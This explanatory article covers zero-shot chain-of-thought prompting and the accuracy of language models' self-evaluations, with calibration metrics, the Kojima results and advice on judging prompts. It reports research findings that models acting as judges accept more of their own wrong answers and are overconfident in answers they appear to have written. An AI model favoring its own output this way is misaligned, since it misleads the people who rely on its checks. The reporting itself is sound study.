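# Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting and the accuracy of a model's self-evaluation

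## What is measured when a model judges its own work

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The user adds an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" to a question and supplies no worked examples. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues introduced the phrase in 2022 and reported large gains on multi-step problems. Developers soon put the same instruction into prompts that ask a model to assess an answer, often one it has just produced, in which case the assessment is called a self-evaluation. People use self-evaluations to filter out wrong answers or to decide when a person should review them. Whether reasoning improves the assessment is a separate question from whether it improves the answer, and studies of the assessment have measured several different things under similar names.

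### Tokens, prompts and reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The temperature setting controls how it picks. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token. At temperature one, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B is a natural first measure of the model's confidence in option B.

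A prompt, the text that a model starts from, is zero-shot if it contains only an instruction and few-shot if it also contains worked examples. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, told models to "think step by step", but their prompt also contained a solved problem about a car's average speed, which makes it few-shot.

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, and a reasoning trace is the chain from a single run. The trace can change the answer because the model computes each new token from all the text before it, including its own reasoning. Sound reasoning makes the right answer more probable, but plausible, mistaken reasoning makes a wrong answer more probable.

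An ordinary model writes a trace because the prompt asks for one, whereas a reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, has been trained to write long traces by default. The traces also differ in kind, and *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that reasoning models tend to explore alternatives, check answers and backtrack.

### The forms a self-evaluation takes

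The simplest judgment is a verdict of right or wrong. In *LUMOS* (2026), a model decides whether a proposed answer to a multiple-choice question is correct. Verdicts can also apply to parts of an answer, as in *Hard2Verify* (2025), where models mark each step of a mathematical solution. A score, say from 1 to 10, suits work such as summaries, where right and wrong are too coarse. In a comparison, the model picks the better of two outputs. This doesn't require a scale, but it also doesn't show whether either output is good.

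A developer can also get a graded figure from a one-word verdict. The prompt shows a question and a proposed answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the developer reads the probability the model assigns to A, called P(True). Where token probabilities are unavailable, the developer can run the prompt many times and count the share of "True" replies. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses both versions. The two can give different figures when the judge reasons first, because a finished reasoning trace tends to push the probability of A towards 0 or 1 (sharpening), while traces from different runs may still reach different verdicts.

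Stated confidence is a confidence level that the model writes out itself. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the model its own full response and has it rate its confidence from 0, "completely unsure", to 100, "absolutely certain". Models can also state their confidence in words. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) offered models seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and assigned the phrases evenly spaced values between 0 and 1.

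### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

Suppose two models each give ten answers and each gets six right. Model 1 reports 90% confidence every time. Model 2 reports 90% for five right answers and one wrong one, and 30% for one right answer and three wrong ones. Both models' answers are 60% accurate, but Model 2's self-evaluations are more accurate.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answers | 0.60 | 0.60 |
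| Accuracy of the verdicts, counting confidence above 50% as "right" | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.162 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The accuracy of a model's verdicts is the share that match the truth. Model 1 in effect marks every answer right, so it judges the six right answers correctly and the other four incorrectly. Model 2 correctly judges five right answers and three wrong ones.

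Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and results. The researcher sorts the judgements into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (judgements in bin ÷ all judgements) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

- Model 1 has a single bin: |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30.
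- Model 2 has two: 6/10 × |5/6 − 0.90| + 4/10 × |1/4 − 0.30| = 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06.

The Brier score is calculated by taking the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome for each judgement, then averaging these values. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

- Model 1: (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = (0.06 + 3.24) ÷ 10 = 0.33.
- Model 2: (5 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 1 × 0.7² + 3 × 0.3²) ÷ 10 = (0.05 + 0.81 + 0.49 + 0.27) ÷ 10 = 0.162.

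AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs to compare.

- Model 1 ties on all of them: 12 ÷ 24 = 0.50, which is chance.
- Model 2 puts the right answer higher in 15 pairs, ties in 8 and puts the wrong answer higher in 1: (15 + 4) ÷ 24 = 0.79.

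No single figure is enough. A third model that reported 60% confidence in every answer and was right 60% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.50, so its confidence could not be used to find the wrong answers. Its Brier score, 0.24, would fall between those of the other two models. The opposite problem, confidence that ranks answers usefully but is poorly calibrated, is common in practice. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) concludes that a model's check of its own answer may help decide when to abstain even if it is a poor estimate of probability. Yoon and colleagues describe ordinary models that reported almost only two confidence levels on multiple-choice tests, 95% when their answer was among the options and 85% when they had to choose the nearest one. These levels rank answers fairly well but are far too high throughout.

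Verdict accuracy can also mislead, because a judge that accepts everything scores whatever share of the answers is right. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 marked the great majority of steps "Correct", so it did well on correct steps from any model but poorly on errors made by stronger models. It is safer to report two numbers, the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted. For filtering, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) propose "verifier gain" in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, defined as the share of right answers among those the judge accepts minus the share among all answers. Model 2 accepts six answers, five of them right, so its gain is 5/6 − 6/10 = 0.23, while Model 1's gain is zero.

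Figures from different papers are rarely exactly comparable. Some researchers use ECE bins of equal width, and others put an equal number of judgements in each bin. Where in the text a researcher reads a token probability can matter much more. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four datasets and compared stated confidence with the probability of the answer's own tokens. This probability reflects how readily the model would write the answer, unlike P(True), which comes from a question about correctness. When read after a bare question, the token probabilities ranked answers worse than stated confidence did, with an average AUROC of 0.568 against 0.702. When read after the prompt that had produced the answers, the token probabilities ranked the same answers better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.757.

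### The P(True) experiments of 2022

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a way to measure self-evaluation. Models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters answered questions at temperature one. Each model then saw the question again with its own answer as the "proposed answer", and the researchers recorded P(True), the probability it assigned to that answer being correct. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, filling in a missing word in a passage, school mathematics problems and short Python programs. The models gave their verdicts without reasoning first.

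The main finding was that P(True) helped predict whether an answer was correct. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues inferred that models were improving faster at checking answers than at producing them. Self-evaluation on the short-answer tasks improved further when the model was shown five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. The benefit was smaller for code and school mathematics, where answers are long.

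The zero-shot results were weaker. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, but it was close to 50% for typical answers and poorly calibrated. Adding worked examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help P(True) rank right answers above wrong ones. However, some of the runs the paper calls zero-shot used a fixed prompt with six examples.

These were also base models, which have only learned to predict text. The chat models that most people use are also trained to follow instructions, which worsens their calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and found that instruction training raised the ECE of the answer probabilities by 0.131 on average. Putting the question in chat format added another 0.027. Chat models are therefore unlikely to match the 2022 calibration curves.

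### Judging one's own answers and judging another model's

Much of the evidence on model judges comes from models grading other models' work. That evidence would apply directly to self-evaluation if a model had no inside knowledge of its own answers and judged them as it judges other models' answers. The first condition roughly holds, in that a model has little inside knowledge of its own answers.

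Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether each model's answers to MMLU questions were right. When the answers were shown, Qwen made better predictions than Llama for both models' answers, including Llama's own. When the answers were hidden, which made knowing the subject better less useful, the two predicted about equally well for either model. Neither model gained a visible advantage from having written the answers itself. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found a modest exception. They trained simple classifiers on models' internal states and tested them only on questions that one model got right and another got wrong. Using a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. However, these classifiers had direct access to the internal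 states, and a model's written verdict may not draw on the same signal.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found that judges were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models of the same family. Judges also missed more errors when the solutions more closely resembled their own. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.86% of the correct steps in its own solutions, compared with 85.09% in GPT-5's, and it caught errors least often in its own. Some of this reflects how difficult Gemini's solutions are to check, as GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in them. Kadavath and colleagues saw something similar in 2022, when judges of every size found smaller models' answers easier to sort into right and wrong.

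Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues controlled for difficulty by keeping the answer identical and changing only where it appeared in the conversation. Models gave an answer more confidence when it appeared in the assistant's turn, as if they had written it, than when it appeared in the user's message. On MMLU the average difference was 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for verbal phrases. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222. The researchers tested every answer option, including ones the model would never have chosen, so the effect comes from apparent authorship. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a related failure, in which models correct errors that appear to come from outside but leave errors in their own output uncorrected.

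Results from judging other models' answers are therefore good evidence of whether a judge has enough knowledge to grade a certain kind of question, and fair evidence of whether a given prompt helps it apply that knowledge. They are poor evidence of how many wrong answers the judge will accept when it grades its own work, especially if the other answers came from weaker or unrelated models.

### Four comparisons that are easily confused

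A study of "chain of thought" and self-evaluation may be making any of these comparisons:

- (a) The judge reasons before its verdict, or gives the verdict at once. The question and the answer stay the same.
- (b) The judge sees the answerer's reasoning along with the final answer, or sees the final answer alone.
- (c) The answerer reasons, answers and then rates its confidence, or answers and rates it at once.
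- (d) A reasoning model and an ordinary model do the same task.

Neither Kadavath and colleagues (2022) nor Lu and colleagues tested whether a judge's own reasoning helps, so their results can't show whether to add "Let's think step by step" to a judging prompt. Kadavath and colleagues collected only direct verdicts, while Lu and colleagues had every judge reason first. Comparing the two papers' results would not settle the question, because the models and tasks differ too.

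Showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer is different from having the judge reason before its verdict, and the term "chain-of-thought" can confuse the two. In *LUMOS*, verification under chain-of-thought prompting means that the judge receives the reasoning that came with the answer. Kadavath and colleagues likewise had their models judge full written solutions to the school mathematics problems, but the models gave their verdicts immediately. Xiao and colleagues trained predictors of correctness on thousands of marked examples, using the question alone, the question with the chosen letter, or the whole response. Each addition improved the predictions, and the phrasing of the response contributed a good deal. This shows that the working contains useful clues, though an untrained judge may not pick them up.

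When a model reasons before answering, its answers change along with its confidence. Fu and colleagues addressed this in a test of seven models on MMLU, using the probability of the chosen letter as the measure of confidence. Reasoning before answering raised that probability for every model, and raised it more on wrong answers than on right ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) worsened for five of the seven models. On questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, it worsened for all seven. GPT-4o's ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.09 on those questions, even though its overall ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.11. Fu and colleagues did not ask any model to assess a finished answer, so their results do not show how reasoning would affect a model acting as a judge.

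Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six datasets and found that the reasoning models stated better-calibrated confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. Two of the reasoning models have identical figures throughout the main tables, which looks like a copying error, so the exact count is less reliable than the direction. Both kinds of model had instructions to reason step by step, so the study compares two kinds of reasoning rather than reasoning with none. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning models' Brier scores improved as their reasoning went on, while the ordinary models scored best before any reasoning.

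Even the comparison between kinds of model can depend on the form of self-evaluation. Lu and colleagues looked at verdicts instead of stated confidence, and found that reasoning training made Qwen models accept more of their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from filtering. They suggest that such models already check their work while solving, which leaves little for another check to find. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama3 families.

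## The "Let's think step by step" prompt and its original results

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested "Let's think step by step" on 12 datasets covering arithmetic, common sense, symbol manipulation and other logic problems. The main model was text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions.

### Two prompts for each question

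Without worked examples to copy, a model may not end its reasoning with a clear final answer. For each question, Kojima and colleagues therefore used a reasoning prompt to get the chain of thought, then an answer prompt to get a final answer that a program could read.

In one test question, Megan gets 11 pieces of candy from neighbors and 5 from her older sister, and eats 8 a day. The task is to find how many days the candy will last.

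1. The reasoning prompt gives the question and starts the answer with "Let's think step by step."
2. The model continues the text. It adds 11 and 5 to get 16 pieces, then divides them into 8 for the first day and 8 for the second.
3. The answer prompt repeats all of this, including the model's reasoning, and adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is".
4. The model completes the sentence with "2".
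5. A program takes the first number in that completion as the answer.

For comparison, the researchers also collected direct answers, using a single prompt with "The answer (arabic numerals) is" immediately after the question. With this prompt, text-davinci-002 produced "3 days".

The answer phrase depended on the type of question. For multiple-choice questions it was "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and the program took the first capital letter in the reply as the answer. For yes-or-no questions, it took the first "yes" or "no". The model ran at temperature zero, so each accuracy figure comes from one reasoning trace per question.

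### The few-shot method

Earlier in 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues had used worked examples to elicit chains of thought (*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*). They wrote eight short arithmetic problems with solutions and put them before the question. In one, a server room has nine computers and gains five more each day from Monday to Thursday. The solution works out that 20 computers were added, adds 9 and 20, and ends with "The answer is 29." The model copies this pattern, so one prompt gets both the reasoning and a readable answer.

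The drawback is that someone has to write suitable examples. When Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 worked examples from a common-sense test and then asked it arithmetic questions from MultiArith, it answered only 27.0% correctly. With "Let's think step by step" and no examples, it answered 78.7% correctly.

Wei and colleagues also tested why the reasoning helps, using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In one variation, the model wrote a row of dots in place of reasoning, which gave it extra tokens but no intermediate steps. In another, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as ordinary few-shot prompting without reasoning. The gain therefore seems to depend on writing meaningful steps before the answer, which is a reason to expect little improvement in a judge's accuracy when it explains its verdict only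 after giving it.

### Results on the 12 datasets

The table shows the accuracy of text-davinci-002 with the researchers' default answer phrases.

| Dataset | Task | Direct answer (%) | "Let's think step by step" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Multi-step arithmetic | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| AQUA-RAT | Multiple-choice algebra | 22.4 | 33.5 |
| SVAMP | Varied word problems | 58.8 | 62.1 |
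| SingleEq | Easier word problems | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| AddSub | Addition and subtraction | 72.2 | 69.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice common sense | 68.8 | 64.6 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions with implicit steps | 12.7 | 54.8 |
| Date Understanding | Working out dates | 49.3 | 67.5 |
| Shuffled Objects | Following a series of swaps | 31.3 | 52.4 |
| Last Letter | Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2 | 57.6 |
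| Coin Flip | Tracking a coin through four turns | 12.8 | 91.4 |

Most of the large gains came on problems that need several steps. SingleEq and AddSub problems rarely do, and reasoning made little difference to them. Reasoning lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 4.2 points.

Worked examples with reasoning still did better than "Let's think step by step." With eight of these examples, text-davinci-002 scored 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. It scored only 33.8% and 15.6% with eight examples that gave just the answers, so most of the benefit came from the reasoning.

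The phrase produced similar gains in Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, raising its accuracy from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. On GSM8K, PaLM answered 35.3% of the questions correctly only with reasoning and 4.8% correctly only without it. In some of the latter cases, the phrase made PaLM produce only blank lines, but in others its reasoning led to a wrong answer. Reasoning can therefore raise overall accuracy while still causing errors on some questions.

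### Model size and wording

The phrase did not help small models. Versions of the original GPT-3 with up to 6.7 billion parameters scored below 3% on MultiArith with or without it, while the 175-billion-parameter version rose from 3.3% to 19.0% with the phrase. Small models often produced text that only looked like reasoning or did not resemble it at all. When asked about packing cupcakes, GPT-2 repeated one sentence about Todd eating them until it reached the length limit. Wei and colleagues found a similar threshold for few-shot prompting, with gains appearing at around 100 billion parameters.

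Kojima and colleagues then compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, again with text-davinci-002. Nine encouraged reasoning, four were misleading and three were irrelevant. These are some of the results:

| Phrase | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7 |
| "First," | 77.3 |
| "Let's think about this logically." | 74.5 |
| "Let's think" | 57.5 |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7 |
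| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8 |
| No phrase (direct answer) | 17.7 |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | 17.5 |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5 |

The irrelevant phrases scored between 13.1% and 17.5%, so adding text and a second prompt was not enough to improve accuracy. Among the phrases that encouraged reasoning, "Let's think step by step" scored 21 points higher than "Let's think" alone. But it beat "First," by only about eight questions out of 600, on one dataset and one model, which is too little evidence to show that its exact wording is the best available.

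### How the answer phrase changes the result

The researchers repeated the main comparison with a plainer answer phrase, "The answer is", which no longer specified the answer's format. On some datasets, this change in wording affected the apparent benefit of reasoning more than anything about the reasoning itself did.

| Dataset and answer phrase | Direct answer (%) | With reasoning (%) | Change (points) |
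|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, "(Yes or No)" in the phrase | 12.7 | 54.8 | +42.1 |
| StrategyQA, plain phrase | 54.3 | 52.3 | −2.0 |
| Coin Flip, "(Yes or No)" in the phrase | 12.8 | 91.4 | +78.6 |
| Coin Flip, plain phrase | 53.8 | 87.8 | +34.0 |
| MultiArith, "(arabic numerals)" in the phrase | 17.7 | 78.7 | +61.0 |
| MultiArith, plain phrase | 22.7 | 79.3 | +56.6 |

Random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so a score of 12.7% suggests that most of the direct replies contained no "yes" or "no" for the program to find. With the plain phrase, the accuracy of direct answers on StrategyQA rose to 54.3% and the gain from reasoning disappeared. The gain on Coin Flip shrank by more than half but was still large, and the gain on MultiArith barely changed. Reasoning lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA with either phrase.

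Right-or-wrong verdicts are binary, like StrategyQA's yes-or-no answers. Anyone comparing direct verdicts with verdicts given after reasoning should first count the replies that the program could not read.

### How the reasoning went wrong

Kojima and colleagues read samples of the reasoning behind right and wrong answers on MultiArith and CommonsenseQA. On MultiArith, the model sometimes reached the right answer and then kept going. In one problem, 15 people, 8 of them children, go to a restaurant where adults pay $5 and children eat free. The model correctly worked out that the 7 adults would pay $35, but then added the 8 children and answered $43. An unnecessary step like this accounted for 5 of the 50 wrong answers in the sample, compared with 1 of 42 when the prompt included worked examples, which show the model where to stop. In other cases the model only restated the question or ran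 out of space before it reached an answer.

On CommonsenseQA, the model often did not choose a single option. When asked what would be necessary for getting in shape, it wrote about exercise, diet and sleep, then answered "B, C, and D". The correct option was B, exercise, and the program counted the answer as right because it took the first capital letter. It also counted a reply that listed all five options to a question whose answer was A. Of 50 right answers on CommonsenseQA, 11 had faulty reasoning, mainly because the model had not chosen one option, compared with 3 of 50 on MultiArith.

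Both problems matter for judging, since a model acting as a judge can abandon a sound verdict as it reasons or end without one. The CommonsenseQA sample also shows that a lenient parser can hide the second problem by recording an undecided reply as a definite answer.

### Which questions still benefit

Two years later, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 published comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answers, from 110 papers. Reasoning raised performance by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other tasks, the average was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. Reasoning did improve results on some of these tasks, including a dialogue-evaluation dataset and stating confidence, but studies of essay scoring showed no gain.

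The researchers also ran 14 models on 20 datasets with zero-shot prompts and found the same pattern. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. Further tests on mathematics and logic suggested that this was because reasoning helped models more with carrying out calculations than with planning a solution. A program that solved the model's equations did better still. These findings fit the 2022 results, including the lack of any gain on CommonsenseQA, and cover far more models and tasks.

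The advantage of worked examples has since shrunk. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that strong models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series did no better at mathematical reasoning with ordinary worked examples than with the zero-shot prompt. The examples mainly made the output follow the expected format.

The size threshold has also fallen. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this partly to developers fine-tuning models for chain-of-thought reasoning. A model with a few billion parameters can now write useful reasoning, so the 2022 failures of small models are a poor guide to how small models perform today.

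### Smaller gains on newer models

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested the instruction "Think step by step" on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. They ran every question 25 times under each prompt. Compared with an instruction to answer directly, "Think step by step" improved the average performance of five ordinary models by 4.4% (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) to 13.5% (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Replies took 35% to 600% longer.

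Running each question 25 times also showed whether a model was consistent. When the researchers counted only questions that a model got right every time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2%. Reasoning helped with some hard questions but introduced occasional errors on easy ones, which matters to anyone who plans to run a prompt once and rely on the result.

Reasoning models gained even less. The instruction improved o3-mini by 2.9% and o4-mini by 3.1%, made Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.3% worse, and increased response times by 20–80%. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to prompting models such as o3 and o4-mini, advises against the phrase, saying it is unnecessary for models that already reason internally and can sometimes hurt performance.

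Ordinary models may not need the phrase either. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) notes that developers now train them on many step-by-step solutions, so they often write one when given only the problem. It suggests that an explicit instruction could even interfere with a model's usual way of reasoning. Meincke and colleagues also found that many models reasoned briefly when the prompt didn't specify how to answer.

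### When the direct answer contains reasoning

Unprompted reasoning also makes the benefit of the phrase harder to measure. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested "Let's think step by step" on 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters. They compared it with two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer and let the model generate at most 16 more tokens.

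Many models ignored the request. On GSM8K, 43% of requested answers ran past 16 tokens, and 63% of those long answers contained at least one real reasoning step. Even when the researchers forbade working "under any circumstances", about a third of the answers were still long. The effect was clearest in Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode switched off. On competition mathematics problems, the phrase improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones.

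The share of long answers explains most of that difference. If long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then:

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − share of long answers) × gain over forced answers

Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions, so the estimate is 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The estimate worked less well outside mathematics. It did not help on HotpotQA, where answers are often long names.

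This makes it risky to compare the gains of 2022 with recent ones. Kojima and colleagues came close to forcing a direct answer by beginning it for the model and counting the first number that followed, while many later studies only asked for one. Some of the apparent decline in the phrase's value therefore comes from "direct" answers that are better because they already include reasoning. The phrase can still help a lot with models that do answer briefly. Ariel and colleagues found that the one-third of their models that benefited most gained an average of 69 points on GSM8K, even though the direct answers used for comparison were only requested.

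Adding examples to the prompt can also change the comparison. When the researchers showed models five questions with answers alone, the share of requested answers on GSM8K that were long fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and average accuracy fell by 5.67 points. The same examples raised the accuracy of forced answers by 2.87 points. A developer who adds answer-only examples to fix the output format may therefore unintentionally stop the model from doing useful reasoning.

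Developers can no longer turn reasoning off in many of the newest models. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 among the models that reject requests to do so. These models decide when and how long to think, and may skip thinking on simple requests. Developers can influence the amount of thinking through an "effort" setting, but they can see only a summary of the reasoning. Several models, including these two, may refuse a prompt that tries to get the internal reasoning into the reply, so Anthropic advises developers to read the separate summary instead.

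## Writing a judging prompt that asks for reasoning first

A reasoning-first judging prompt has four parts:

1. The criterion, which is what the judge has to decide, such as whether an answer is correct or which of two summaries is more accurate.
2. The material, which is the original question and the answer to assess, or two answers to compare, with labels showing where each begins and ends.
3. The request for reasoning, such as "Let's think step by step."
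4. The verdict format, which is the exact wording the judge may use and where it must appear.

Some published prompts put the criterion after the material. Putting it first makes sense because a model processes text in order, so it can take the criterion into account as it reads the answer.

The same parts work for verdicts, scores, comparisons and rankings of a longer list of outputs. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) include ranking in *From Generation to Judgment*, their survey of model judges. In each case, the answer format has to be strict enough for a program to read. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives the example of a judge that writes "low relevance" when the prompt asked for a number.

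When a model judges its own answer, that answer should appear in a new prompt as text to assess, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn.

### A complete prompt

This prompt asks for a verdict on a single answer:

```
Decide whether the proposed answer to the question below is right.
It is right only if the final figure is correct and respects every
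condition in the question. Ignore style and length.

QUESTION
A shop sells pens only in packs of 6, at $4 a pack. A teacher needs
40 pens. What is the least she can pay?

PROPOSED ANSWER
40 ÷ 6 × $4 = $26.67

Let's think step by step. Solve the question yourself, then compare
your result with the proposed answer. Do not give a verdict until
you have done both.

Finish with one line, in one of these two forms:
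Verdict: RIGHT
Verdict: WRONG
```

A good reply might read:

```
The shop sells only whole packs. Six packs hold 36 pens, which is
too few. Seven packs hold 42, which is enough. Seven packs cost
7 × $4 = $28. The proposed answer is $26.67, which is the price of
6.67 packs, and the teacher cannot buy part of a pack.
Verdict: WRONG
```

The program that reads the reply should look only at the last line beginning "Verdict:", because the reasoning may contain both verdict words. "RIGHT" and "WRONG" are safer than "CORRECT" and "INCORRECT", since a plain text search for "CORRECT" also finds it inside "INCORRECT". If the reply has no verdict line, perhaps because the judge reached its output limit, the program should record it as unreadable rather than guess.

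A developer can also ask for the verdict in a second prompt, as Kojima and colleagues did to get final answers. This takes an extra call, but it makes a readable verdict more likely and gives the developer a fixed place to read the verdict's token probability.

### Why the reasons have to come first

If a model gives its verdict before its explanation, the explanation cannot influence the verdict, though the model may still do some useful processing internally before it answers. The verdict instead influences the explanation, because it is already in the text when the model writes the explanation, and the model can produce a plausible defense of a wrong verdict. Wei and colleagues saw the same limit on ordinary questions, where reasoning written after the answer did not help.

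Some early judging prompts asked for scores before the explanation. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) took a template that asked for two scores on the first line and an explanation below, and rewrote it to ask for the explanation first. They compared both versions with human judgements on 80 questions, each answered by ChatGPT and by an open model, Vicuna-13B. With the explanation first, GPT-4's agreement with the human majority rose from 52.7% to 56.5%, and ChatGPT's rose from 44.4% to 52.6%. On average, each of the three human annotators agreed with the majority 71.7% of the time. Both templates asked for an explanation, so the main difference was its position. GPT-4's gain is small, because on 80 questions it means only about three more judgements that match the human majority.

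The order of fields in a structured reply can have the same effect. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, had four OpenAI models score 25 sets of flawed dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The replies were in JSON, a format that labels each piece of data. One version of GPT-4 gave these average scores:

| Fields in the reply | Average score |
|---|---|
| Score only | 3.13 |
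| Score, then reasons | 3.26 |
| Reasons, then score | 5.34 |

Asking for reasons before the score raised it by about two points, while asking for them afterward made almost no difference. A newer version of GPT-4 gave about the same score in either order (7.69 with the score first, 7.54 with the reasons first). Chen and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings, so the experiment shows that order can change a score but not that the new score is more accurate.

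*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a JSON format that starts with an analysis of each response, which can inform the scores that follow. But its "reasoning" field comes after the "winner" field, so what the judge writes there can't affect its choice. Field order should matter less for reasoning models, which do most of their reasoning before the visible reply begins.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested how consistent judges were when they had to give a verdict without first explaining their reasoning, as they normally did. On the easier of two test sets, most judges did worse without the explanation, including many strong models. On the harder set, weaker models often did much worse, while a few of the best models did about as well or slightly better.

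### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used "Let's think step by step" for judging when they trained a chat assistant at Anthropic to be less harmful.

Developers often train assistants on human preferences. People choose the better of two responses to the same message. The developer uses many such choices to train a preference model, which learns to give higher scores to the kinds of response people chose. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring responses more often. With AI feedback, a language model makes the choices instead of people. Bai and colleagues used AI feedback for harmlessness, with 182,831 comparisons, and kept human choices for helpfulness.

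The feedback model, which made these choices, received a conversation, two possible responses labelled (A) and (B), and a principle for choosing between them. The researchers had written 16 principles and picked one at random for each comparison. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". In the direct version, the prompt ended with "The answer is:" and the researchers read the probabilities of A and B. In the reasoning version, the feedback model's reply began with "Let's think step-by-step:", followed by a chain of thought and then its choice.

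One of the sample comparisons in the prompt shows the intended reasoning. A parent says their daughter got into a fight at school and is now hiding in her room, and asks what to do. Response A offers to help and asks the parent to say more. Response B asks how old the daughter is. The sample reasoning is that A does not address the question, while B is useful because the best approach depends on the daughter's age. The verdict that B is better comes after this reasoning.

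The researchers also tested whether models could make such choices accurately, using 438 pairs of responses in which one was known to be more helpful, honest or harmless. Models could already get well over 90% of the 221 pairs from earlier work right, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. In some, an evasive response counted as worse than one that was both harmless and helpful. Reasoning first significantly improved the accuracy of the larger models, and averaging the probabilities from five reasoning traces improved it a little more. The results, which appear only in a chart without exact figures, suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, would be able to compete with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human choices.

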